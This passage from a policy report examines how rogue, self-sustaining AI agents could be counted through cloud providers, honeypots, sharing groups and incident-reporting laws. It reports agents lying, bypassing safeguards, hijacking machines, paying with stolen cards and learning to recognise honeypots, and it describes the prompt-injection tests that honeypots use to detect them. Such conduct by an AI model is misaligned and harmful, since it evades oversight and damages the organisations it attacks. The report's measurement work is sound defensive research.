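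More recent figures are hard to compare with the original ones. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The researchers had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. July could still be a record for a calendar month, since those 32 days straddle February and March, but both periods averaged about 10 incidents a day. If the method stayed the same, incidents fell by about half between early March and June and then returned to their earlier level, rather than growing steadily. If the method changed, comparing the two periods requires knowing how it changed.

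Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year. A change in how developers use one website could therefore change the monthly count.

### When independent observers disagree

One way to check a series is to compare it with others that measure the same thing. Researchers have done this for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working. In a direct attack, the traffic goes straight to the target. In a reflected attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers, with the target's address given as the sender, and those servers send much larger replies to the target.

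*The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) compared ten series of weekly attack counts from 2019 to mid-2023. The data came from two network telescopes, two networks of decoy servers, the security companies Netscout and Akamai, and a European internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another.

Four of the five series on direct attacks rose over the whole period, while Akamai's fell slightly. At the internet exchange, attacks in the first half of 2023 reached about 30 times their level at the start of the series, but at Akamai even the peaks in those months stayed below 1.3 times the starting level.

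The five series on reflected attacks agreed better at first, all rising in 2020 and falling in 2021. In 2022 three kept falling and two levelled off. No two series moved alike over the whole period.

Correlations between the weekly counts were weak to moderate. A correlation of 1 means that two series rank the weeks in the same order, and 0 means no such relationship. The statistically significant correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4 for direct attacks and from about 0.2 to 0.6 for reflected ones.

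Observers that saw many of the same attacks could still find different trends. The larger telescope recorded 87 per cent of the smaller one's targets, yet the smaller telescope had its highest peaks in early 2022 and the larger one in spring 2023. Each decoy network shared more than half of its targets with the other, but in 2023 their counts moved in opposite directions.

Only 0.55 per cent of the 28.5 million targets seen by at least one of these four observers appeared in the records of all four. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the telescopes detect direct attacks and the decoys detect reflected ones, so a target had to suffer both kinds on the same day to appear in all four.

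Hiesgen and colleagues attribute much of the divergence to the observers' different vantage points. Akamai sees attacks on customers that can reroute their traffic through its network. The internet exchange counts attacks only in traffic that its customers have asked it to discard, so the count can change when customers make different requests. The researchers expressed each series relative to its own starting level but didn't correct for growth in customers, traffic or coverage. A company that gained customers could therefore report more attacks while the true number stayed flat, just as a new cloud provider raises the count of rogue agents from 400 to 600.

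Commercial interests add to the confusion. The same researchers read 24 reports by 22 companies that sell protection against these attacks. Even the most detailed reports didn't clearly explain how the company identified an attack, and some picked out numbers that made the threat seem to be growing. Cloud providers would be under the opposite pressure, because a rising number of rogue agents would embarrass them.

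The comparison suggests that an analyst could trust a large change that most holders report, like the rise in reflected attacks in 2020, but not a monthly change of 10 or 20 per cent at one company. Holders can also agree and still be wrong. If rogue agents moved from rented machines to hijacked ones, every cloud provider would report a fall even if the total number of agents stayed the same.

### Comparing the same holders

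The simplest way to keep the count comparable is to include only holders that reported in both months. If the population falls from 1,000 to 700 agents as a new provider joins, the count from this fixed panel falls from 400 to 280. That 30 per cent fall is correct if the agents disappeared evenly across providers. The new provider's 140 agents enter the comparison the following month.

The panel can change gradually. Analysts compare January with February using the holders that reported in both months, then February with March using the holders that reported in both, and multiply the two changes. Statisticians use the same approach for price indices when products enter and leave the shops. Errors also multiply, so a series built this way can drift after a few years.

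A fixed panel doesn't solve the problem of agents moving to firms outside it, and can make it worse, because analysts who stick to the old panel will ignore a new provider that rogue agents are moving to in large numbers. They would need to check coverage separately.

Hiesgen and colleagues tried a comparison that required little from companies. They gave the companies a combined list of attack targets from the telescopes and decoys, and the companies checked it against their private records. The list contained 23 per cent of the targets in Netscout's sample and 33 per cent of those in Akamai's. Repeating this comparison every month could show whether coverage was changing, although it would need the same assumptions about independence as capture-recapture.

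### Changing the method without breaking the series

Holders will and should keep improving their detectors. To prevent an improvement from looking like growth in the number of agents, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Suppose that in June the old detector finds 200 rogue agents and the new one finds 320, or 1.6 times as many. In July the new one finds 352. Dividing by 1.6 gives 220 on the old scale, a rise of 10 per cent since June. Comparing 352 directly with the old detector's 200 would wrongly show a rise of 76 per cent.

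This takes staff time, because someone has to check two sets of alarms. The ratio of 1.6 may also change. If the new detector is especially good at spotting one type of agent and that type spreads, the ratio will rise. Running both detectors for several months would show whether the ratio is stable.

Another option is to apply the new method to old records. The Observatory did something like this when it scored posts from all five months with Claude Opus 4.6. That model came out in February 2026, so the researchers must have scored the October posts months after people wrote them. A model provider that deletes transcripts after 30 days can't go back that far unless it keeps a sample, which gives its customers somewhat less privacy.

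A holder can also test every version of its detector on the same set of known cases. This matters because replacing one language model with another could suddenly and considerably change the Observatory's count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score 52 posts and compared nine models' scores with theirs, using a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts scored 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus, but the weakest model scored no higher than 0.40.

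MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar trial of eight models for sorting reports of AI incidents. But such test sets go out of date as agents change.

### Dividing by use

Analysts can also divide a count by a measure of activity, such as the number of accounts a provider has. If a provider flags 100 accounts out of a million one year and 200 out of two million the next, the rate hasn't changed, which suggests its customers are no more likely to be rogue agents than before. But the number of flagged accounts has doubled, and defenders who saw only the rate would miss the increase.

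Denominators are more useful for checking coverage. If the participating cloud providers' share of all rented GPUs rises from 40 to 60 per cent, an analyst should expect the count to rise even if the number of rogue agents has not changed. The size of the rise is harder to predict, because rogue agents may prefer providers that do little to vet their customers.

Companies also guard their customer numbers. Hiesgen and colleagues got round this by accepting figures relative to a starting level, which let companies keep the absolute numbers private. But an analyst counting rogue agents can't add up relative figures. If one provider's count has doubled and another's has halved, the analyst can't tell whether the total rose or fell without knowing how large each count was.

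### Late reports and published revisions

Some cases come to light long after they happen, such as the Australian breach that took nearly three months to confirm. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection, assigned numbers to 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and the first on its list had happened in March. In an earlier round-up for the same database, Atherton (2025) also noted that some events had surfaced late. Counting by entry date therefore puts some incidents in the wrong month, while counting by incident date makes the most recent months look too low because their late reports haven't arrived.

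Analysts can correct for this if reports arrive at a regular pace:

estimated final count = cases reported so far / share normally reported by this point

Suppose holders normally report half of a month's cases by the end of that month. If they have reported 60 July cases by 31 July, the July estimate is 60 / 0.5 = 120.

The correction becomes inaccurate when the pace of reporting changes. If holders now report faster and those 60 cases are 75 per cent of the total, the true figure is 80 and the estimate of 120 is 50 per cent too high. Estimating the pace also requires a history of similar cases, and nobody has one for self-sustaining agents.

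Every published figure will then need revising, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals did. A useful revision gives the old number beside the new one and shows how much of the change came from late reports, removed false positives, merged duplicates and changed definitions. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a higher figure for June reflects more rogue agents or better counting. Hiesgen and colleagues suggest that companies or a third party publish past versions of industry reports, since companies sometimes make only the latest one available. Frequent revisions will show that early figures are unreliable, which anyone using them to plan a takedown should know.

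### Decoys that stay the same

All of these repairs adjust holders' records, but the holders' customers and methods keep changing. A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to attract attackers and record what they do. It has no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. If its operator keeps its location and settings the same, it can act as a sentinel, a fixed point for measuring change.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, built a honeypot for AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes it as a server that looks poorly protected and accepts remote logins. Palisade ran it at 10 internet addresses in various countries and gave some of the addresses names that sounded sensitive.

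The server tests each visitor in two steps. First, it hides instructions in its messages and files for any language model that reads them to do something unusual. Ordinary attack software can't understand these instructions, but a person could, so the second test measures how quickly the visitor replies. People need time to read and type, whereas the AI agents in the researchers' trials typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Palisade calls a visitor that passes the first test a potential AI agent and one that passes both a confirmed agent.

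Palisade Research's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts to interact with it in about three months, 8 of them from potential agents. By December 2025, its dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The later 8.5 million attempts therefore included 6 potential agents, compared with 8 in the first 8.1 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

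The dashboard lists 14 attempts, but there may have been fewer than 14 rogue agents. The attempts came from seven addresses, and three of those account for ten of them, so one agent may have come back several times. A confirmed agent also isn't necessarily rogue, since a criminal or a security researcher could have sent it.

There are also far too few detections for a monthly series. To distinguish a doubling from chance at the usual 95 per cent level, an analyst needs about 12 detections in the earlier period. Palisade found roughly one potential agent a month, so it would need at least 12 times as many honeypots to detect a doubling from one month to the next. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents, which would be cheaper than building a new network.

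A decoy's detection rate can change as agents change, even if the decoy stays the same. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that attacking agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them. Reworr and Volkov set their tests using agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model may be better at ignoring stray instructions, and one that reasons at length before it acts may reply slowly enough to pass for a person. Operators could measure these changes by sending their own test agents to the decoys every month, as long as they kept adding new models. They could also run updated decoys alongside the old ones for a while, as with any other change of method.

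Relying on any one sentinel is risky, because the two honeypot networks in the DDoS research showed trends in different directions. Honeypots also can't detect an agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody.

Still, a large network of decoys could provide evidence about agents that leave the participating holders. Suppose the holders' count falls from 400 to 200 while the decoys detect 50 agents a month before and after. The agents have probably moved, and the holders should look for the firm now hosting them. If the decoys' detections also fall by half, to 25 a month, it is more likely that half of the agents have stopped, although they may only have learned to avoid the decoys.

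## What voluntary sharing groups already exchange

To find out whether rogue agents have moved to another firm, somebody has to ask that firm. Companies and governments could ask through the many groups they already have, most of which exist to stop fraud and break-ins. When one member sees an attack, it warns the others so they can block it.

A group can be good at sharing warnings and still help little with counting. A warning is still useful if two members send it, if it lists only one of an attacker's ten addresses, or if nobody announces that the attack has ended, but any of these would distort a count.

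### Why a blocked address is a poor unit

Members of these groups mostly exchange indicators, such as IP addresses, domain names and hashes of malicious files. Addresses can badly misstate the number of machines, as they did for the Torpig botnet. Blocking makes this worse, because the number of addresses then depends on what defenders do. Suppose that 20 rogue agents use one address each and move to new ones whenever members share and block the old ones. If members block four sets of addresses in a month, they will have shared 80 addresses for the same 20 agents, instead of the 20 they would have shared without blocking.

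Warnings can also go out of date. A cloud provider may reassign an address to an innocent customer while it is still on other companies' blocklists. STIX, a widely used format for passing indicators between computers, has optional fields for when somebody last saw an indicator and when it expires, but a member that only wants to block an address can leave them empty.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that warnings about attacking agents give low priority to addresses and hashes, which agents can easily change, and favour descriptions of an attacker's methods, which are harder to change. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that 79 per cent of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware, so there may be no malicious file to identify. Their advice is good for detecting agents, but methods are no better than addresses for counting them, because a hundred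 unrelated agents may attack in the same way, especially if they run on the same model.

### Industry groups and the planned AI center

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets firms in one industry exchange security warnings. The financial industry's version, FS-ISAC, has thousands of members, including banks, insurers and payment companies, in dozens of countries. Members send indicators and written alerts, and an automated feed distributes the indicators in STIX format. Each member decides what to send and can send it anonymously. Anonymity encourages sharing but makes it harder for an analyst to ask two banks whether they are describing the same attack.

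Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that ISACs are poorly suited to this threat because agents operate across industries. For instance, if an agent rented a machine from a cloud provider, paid with a stolen card and attacked a phone company, three ISACs could each hold a record of the agent.

The number of groups is also growing. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reports that eight US communications companies founded a new ISAC to fill gaps in what each company sees on its own. The new group builds on an older communications ISAC coordinated by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It may well improve detection, but one attack on a phone company could now appear in two ISACs.

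The US government has planned an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI since July 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber director. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's ISAC, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing groups instead.

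In February 2026 the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still a memo awaiting a decision. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Later that year, Mittelsteadt and colleagues described the center as a proposal, and the government doesn't appear to have opened it since.

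CISA's role in AI security has become less clear. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that the agency was missing from public discussion of the new task force. Ten days later the task force discussed ways to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. For now, companies can follow the voluntary procedures for sharing AI security information that CISA published in January 2025.

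Even a working AI-ISAC might not get chat logs and records of a model's reasoning, which are the evidence most likely to show that an agent was acting and what authority it had. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that privacy concerns about a government-led center could deter companies from sharing these records.

The government has moved faster on software flaws. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that an executive order had established the month before. Companies can voluntarily send it reports of flaws found by AI tools, and officials check the reports, remove duplicates and help distribute fixes, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Officials can recognise duplicates because two reports of the same flaw concern the same piece of software. But counting flaws doesn't show how many rogue agents there are, because a thousand agents can use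 one flaw and most flaws may never be used by any.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies with the most detailed records of agents have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to models and "capabilities of concern", which the forum's *Progress Update* says include a model's ability to act autonomously. *Progress Update* also reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards), improved safety procedures and information about security flaws.

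A running rogue agent doesn't fit easily into this agreement. The Forum defines threats as attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them, which was not the main aim of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have shared the attack as evidence of a capability, but the other members would not necessarily have learned how many agents took part.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily, and the Forum publishes no totals, schedule or standard format for what they exchange. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) says that exchanges with governments may be informal and depend on what both sides find useful. It distinguishes this from incident reporting, which usually goes one way, from companies to an authority, within a set time after an incident, and a monthly count would need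 that kind of regularity.

The Forum's membership rule excludes companies that rent out GPUs without building frontier models, and those companies may be the only ones with records of a self-sustaining agent that runs an open-weight model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that the rule excludes cloud platforms, which is only partly right, because the members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the three largest clouds. These three could compare cloud accounts as well as models, but the agreement's three categories don't commit them to do so.

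### What 700 million fraud signals measure

The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) brings together the widest range of holders of any of these groups. It is a British non-profit that collects signs of online scams from technology companies, financial institutions and firms that run internet infrastructure. SecurityBrief UK's *Craig Newmark backs Global Signal Exchange anti-fraud push* (2026) describes a signal as a piece of information about suspected abuse, such as a web link, a domain, an IP address or an email detail. Members exchange signals in near real time through a shared database. According to GASA's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025), they control who receives their data. Two members that counted the signals available to them could therefore get different totals.

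The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) grew from 40 million signals at its launch in late 2024 to more than 700 million by the start of 2026. *Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model* (Tarre, 2026) put the figure at 1.2 billion in June. Treating these totals as counts of scams would imply that scams increased more than 17-fold in little over a year and then by about 70% in six months.

Scams almost certainly did not grow as fast as the Global Signal Exchange's count, which rose from 380 million signals in September 2025 to 1.2 billion. PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing* attributes the growth partly to new partners and new types of data. Google's *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* shows that even the first 40 million signals were already in a founding partner's database. The published figures also seem to be running totals, which would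 still include a scam website that closed last year.

The number of members is a poor guide to the number of signals. GASA, the anti-scam alliance that helped found the Global Signal Exchange (GSE), announced a total of more than 220 million signals from 29 data providers. By July 2025 there were over 320 million from 32 providers, according to Identity Week's *Microsoft and Meta join the Global Signal Exchange*. Signals had increased by about 45 per cent, while providers had increased by 10 per cent.

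Cifas, a British fraud prevention service with nearly 800 member organisations, later joined and contributed almost 500 new signals on its first day, as Sims reported in Security Matters magazine. At that rate it would add about 180,000 a year, or 0.015 per cent of 1.2 billion. Adding one large company's database could therefore change the total far more than adding hundreds of smaller organisations. To correct for changes in membership, an analyst would need separate figures for each provider.

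The GSE also reports that about 60 per cent of the signals members receive are new to them. This is good evidence that each member's coverage is incomplete and that pooling helps. It might also seem to allow a capture-recapture estimate. If a bank already knew 40 of the 100 scam domains that another member sent it, the estimated total would be two and a half times the number on the bank's own list.

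The published 60 per cent can't support this calculation because it combines many pairs of members and several types of signal, and because members choose where their signals go. If they became better at sending each signal to the companies that lacked it, the share of new signals would rise even if the number of scams did not. A new signal may also belong to a scam the recipient already knows about. A bank might know four of the ten domains that one gang uses and learn the other six through the GSE. Then 60 per cent of the ten signals would be new to the bank, but it would still have only one gang to count. A scam that no member has noticed doesn't affect the figure.

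The GSE is trying to reduce false alarms. In June 2026, according to PPC Land, it introduced an automated way for members to say whether the signals they received matched real fraud. The database can otherwise grow without becoming more accurate. If members report back consistently, the GSE could estimate its false-positive rate for each type of signal, which few of the other groups could do.

Unreported scams would remain a problem. In preliminary research by the GSE's parent organisation, 71 per cent of people who had experienced a scam didn't try to report it. If the share who reported rose from 29 to 40 per cent, the number of reports would rise by 38 per cent even if the number of scams stayed the same.

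### Exchange between CERTs

National CERTs reach one another through FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a worldwide association that also includes companies' security teams. A CERT can find the right team abroad and send it a case by encrypted email, or share indicators through MISP, an open-source platform. Teams choose what to send and when. They often mark it using the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels show how far the recipient may pass information on. If a CERT restricts a case to named recipients, an outside analyst can't use the individual record.

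The EU's CSIRTs Network is a smaller group (CSIRT is another term for CERT). It connects the teams that member states designate with the one that protects the EU's own institutions. They meet regularly and exchange indicators and assessments when an incident affects several countries. EU law requires some reports, but otherwise each team has a good deal of discretion over what it shares.

Neither network gives each attack a case number shared by all the teams. An agent that attacks organisations in ten countries could therefore produce ten cases. A CERT that passes on another country's warning could add an eleventh, as Thailand's could have done with the Hugging Face attack. A shared case number would remove many of these duplicates, but it would not help with attacks that the victims never noticed, such as those on Indian organisations.

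### What members hold back

Members of a sharing group send warnings and receive others that help protect their customers. They would get less in return for contributing to a count. A cloud provider that searched its accounts and found no rogue agents has nothing to report to a group that exists to block attacks, but an analyst counting agents needs to know that the search found none. If the provider sends nothing, the analyst can't tell whether it found no agents, didn't look or didn't want to say.

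Companies that find rogue agents have reasons not to report them. Reporting takes staff time, may expose customers' data and could embarrass the company or lead to a lawsuit. CNA reports that the White House task force has discussed how infrastructure companies could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The known cases suggest that companies withhold a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models, many of them not public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. By the end of October, the security company Manifold had found 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions their operators didn't intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. These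 two numbers can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, because most of the incidents under investigation caused no known harm and many occurred in tests. But a count based on public reports would leave out most of what the developers were examining.

Public reports also arrive late and incomplete. The median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days, so a June count published at the end of July would miss more than half of the cases. The true delay is probably longer, since the median excludes cases that companies haven't disclosed yet. Only 12 per cent of the 59 reports gave the exact model and version, which an analyst would need to tell whether two reports concerned the same kind of agent.

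Sometimes only one company can decide whether others learn of an incident. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own monitoring detected the espionage campaign of September 2025. If Anthropic had not disclosed it, the other members of any sharing group might have had nothing to add to a count.

In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a scheme for reporting AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, under independent governance and with a focus on learning rather than blame (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expected the near-miss reports to be the most valuable part, because companies never publish cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails.

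Confidential reports would probably improve coverage. The draft would turn them into guidance and detection rules, but it includes no promise of a regular total. Shared detection rules could still help with counting if every holder used the same version and recorded when the rules changed. OpenAI has also told ITPro that it is developing a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

### Measurements that already cross borders

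Regular international counts of online threats exist, and the best ones measure threats directly instead of asking members how many cases they have found. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet every day for machines with exposed or vulnerable services. It also runs honeypots, as well as sinkholes like the one the Torpig researchers set up, a type of server that infected machines contact.

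Shadowserver sends free daily reports to about 200 national CERTs and thousands of network owners. Each report is a machine-readable list of the affected addresses in the recipient's country or network, with the time and the type of problem. Shadowserver also publishes daily totals by country. It produces the figures for each country in the same way, and a national CERT cannot change them by deciding not to report.

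The totals still have the usual weakness of counting addresses, although counting them one day at a time limits the error. Coverage depends on what Shadowserver is measuring. A scan can reach nearly every public IPv4 address, so it gives a fairly complete picture of exposed services, but a sinkhole detects only infections that contact a domain defenders control. When Shadowserver adds a test or sinkhole, the overall total may jump, but an analyst can separate the figures by type of problem and compare only the types that were already being counted.

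Domain names are easier to count than machines. ICANN counts domains that established blocklists associate with phishing, malware, botnets or spam, and publishes regular figures through a system called Domain Metrica. Every registrar and blocklist writes a given domain name the same way, so ICANN can remove duplicates exactly. Because it also knows how many names each participating registry has, it can calculate the rate of abuse as well as the number of cases.

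The NetBeacon Institute, funded by the organisation that runs .org, publishes monthly figures on phishing and malware. Its analysts try to separate domains that criminals registered from legitimate websites they hacked. The analysts also check whether the harmful content is still online, which lets them measure how long registrars and hosting companies take to act. Anyone counting rogue agents similarly needs to distinguish accounts that agents opened from accounts they hijacked, and to check which agents are still running.

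The table below compares the arrangements on the four conditions for a population time series. The AI-ISAC is not included because it has no known operations to assess.

| Arrangement | Same unit | No double counting | Known coverage | Stable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACs | No: indicators and written alerts | No: reports may be anonymous and groups overlap | No: members choose what to send | No: members use their own detectors |
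| Frontier Model Forum | No published unit | Feasible among six companies, but no public evidence of it | No: members choose what to send | No published method for counting |
| Global Signal Exchange | No: links, domains, addresses and email details | Only for identical signals | No: it changes as partners join | No: new types of data keep arriving |
| FIRST and the CSIRTs Network | No: cases and indicators | No: one attack can have several case numbers | No: victims may not notice or report | No: national practices differ |
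| Shadowserver | Yes: addresses per day, by type of problem | Partly: a machine can change address | Good for exposed services, poor for infections | Mostly: analysts can separate new tests |
| ICANN and NetBeacon | Yes: domain names | Yes | Partly: total domains known, undetected abuse unknown | Partly: blocklists change |

Cloud providers could adapt the domain method. A provider's name and an account number together identify one account, just as a domain name identifies one website. If every provider checked its accounts on the same day under the same rules, an independent organisation could add up the rogue accounts without counting any twice. A week later, it could ask how many were still running, as NetBeacon does with phishing sites. If providers also counted the instances on each account, they could report totals in the default unit. Shadowserver's honeypots and sinkholes might add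 evidence about agents that run on hijacked machines and have no cloud account of their own.

This would meet the first two conditions for rented machines and make the fourth manageable. Coverage would be harder to achieve. Shadowserver can scan a public address without its owner's help, but it can't look inside a customer's rented server, so an independent organisation would depend on cloud providers to look on its behalf. ICANN and NetBeacon start from blocklists that many companies update daily because their customers pay for protection from phishing. No comparable list of rogue agents exists, so cloud providers would have to find the agents before anyone could count them this way.

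## What the law requires, permits and forbids holders to share

An independent organisation could count the rogue accounts across all cloud providers only if the providers looked for them and shared what they found. A law could require both. The existing laws that come closest deal with break-ins, money laundering and personal data, and most of them are about to change.

| Law or proposal | What it offers a count | Position in early December 2026 |
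|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Reports of serious incidents | In force |
| CIRCIA, a US law on incident reporting | Reports of serious incidents in critical industries | Passed in 2022, but the duties await a final rule |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (US) | Legal protection for companies that share warnings | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Reports of suspicious payments, and limited sharing between banks | Adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027 |
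| Changes to EU privacy and incident-reporting rules | National reporting portals and a clearer rule on disguised data | Proposed |

### Reporting an attack

NIS2, formally the EU's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies to organisations it classes as essential or important. Article 23 requires them to notify their national CERT or another authority of any incident that has a significant impact on their services. *Incident reporting*, a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services.

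Suppose a rogue agent opens an account at a cloud provider, pays its bills and attacks a hospital. The hospital may have to report the attack if it seriously disrupts the hospital's work. Even if NIS2 covers the provider, Article 23 doesn't require it to report the attack unless the agent also damaged the provider's own service.

This trigger also leaves out some hijacked machines. When an agent took over a customer's application at Modal in July, the company could say that its platform was not compromised. Such a provider would probably have no duty to report under a rule like Article 23, because only the customer's application failed.

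Legiscope's *NIS2 incident reporting* estimates that the directive covers more than 160,000 organisations and lists three deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Unlike members of voluntary groups, companies covered by the directive risk fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover if they fail to comply, which gives them an extra reason to report.

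The three deadlines also mean that a company reports the same attack three times. A company that discovers an attack on 28 June might send its warning on 29 June, its notification on 1 July and its final report around the end of July. The CERT would have to file all three under one case, and June's figure would stay provisional until about the start of August. ENISA adds that member states can set many of the details themselves, so two countries might treat the same attack differently.

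The United States is preparing a similar reporting requirement. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies don't have to report until the cybersecurity agency, CISA, issues its final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, which was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*.

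National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. The proposed version would require larger companies in 16 critical sectors to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule could cover many cloud providers.

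The reporting requirement would probably not make holders report an agent that merely rents a machine. A covered incident has to be one that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. An agent using a machine it has paid for may jeopardise other people's systems, but not its host's. The company that the agent attacks would have to report the incident if it works in a covered sector and the harm is substantial.

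Under both laws, the deadline also starts only when somebody notices the incident. India's six-hour deadline therefore never began for the organisations that developers' agents had entered undetected, and a 72-hour deadline would not have begun either.

CIRCIA would still improve the evidence. Frank Balonis, a security executive at Kiteworks, told Infosecurity Magazine that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. Under the proposed rule, they would have to keep records of each reported incident for two years, far longer than the 90 days of history AWS keeps for its customers by default. They would also have to send updates as they learned more, which would help analysts revise their counts for earlier months.

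In November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for the reports it already receives, most of them voluntary. The form uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that staff can compare reports and connect incidents that look unrelated. That should help with record linkage. Counting rogue agents would also require the form to record whether an AI agent carried out the attack and whether anyone had authorised it.

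When the reporting duty begins, the number of reports will probably jump, whether or not attacks become more common. Analysts would then have to start a new data series, but they can't yet say in which month. CISA has already missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and targets in May and September 2026.

### Changes ahead in Europe

European figures may also soon stop being comparable with earlier ones, because the EU's reporting rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states' governments had agreed a negotiating position on simpler rules for privacy and incident reporting. The rules themselves have not changed yet.

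The European Commission proposed one EU-level portal where organisations could report an incident under several laws at once. EU governments prefer a portal in each country, with an EU-level information point, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Either version could help an analyst recognise that a company had reported the same break-in under two laws. If an agent attacked organisations in ten countries, the Commission's version would work much better because one office would receive all the reports. The governments' version is meant to provide clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents, which might reduce that advantage.

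The governments also want companies to report a personal data breach only when it is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned, and to give them 96 hours to report it (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The higher threshold would reduce the number of reports even if breaches continued at the same rate.

Nobody can base a series of figures on rogue agents on the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until those duties begin. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Governments gave the amendment their final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

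### Reporting a payment

Banks already look for suspicious customers, and the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will give them one set of rules. It applies from 10 July 2027, according to the Dutch central bank (DNB) guide *European AML/CFT framework*. The regulation covers "obliged entities", businesses such as banks and notaries that must check their customers and report suspicions.

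An obliged entity must report when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money or activity is connected with crime. The duty applies whatever the amount and also covers attempted payments. The report goes to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a national office that collects and analyses such reports.

Renting a server with a stolen card would probably meet the test for a report to a financial intelligence unit (FIU) once the bank realised the card was stolen. An agent that earned its money legally and paid its bills might not meet it, because acting without a developer's permission isn't in itself a sign of crime. Reports to FIUs would therefore over-represent agents that steal. If agents moved from theft to paid work, reports would fall even while the number of rogue agents grew.

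The regulation also requires a report when a business becomes suspicious because it can't complete its checks on a customer. These reports could reveal agents early, since every model in the RepliBench tests failed the simulated identity checks. But counting them would measure failed attempts rather than agents. An agent that failed at ten banks could generate ten reports, and one that succeeded at the first bank might generate none.

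In 2024, a Dutch member of parliament asked whether banks could exchange information to stop rejected customers from trying another bank. Finance Minister Steven van Weyenberg answered that the regulation contained no duty like the one in a Dutch bill (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2024). He thought the Netherlands probably could not add the duty itself, but that banks might reach the same goal by setting up a joint facility.

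Dutch ministers are also preparing to let banks check customers' details directly against the national population register. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgang nieuwe anti-witwasaanpak* (2025), a progress letter to parliament, limits this access to the data that banks legally need about individuals and their representatives. The check would make it harder for an agent to open an account under an invented name, but it would be less effective against an agent using a real person's stolen details.

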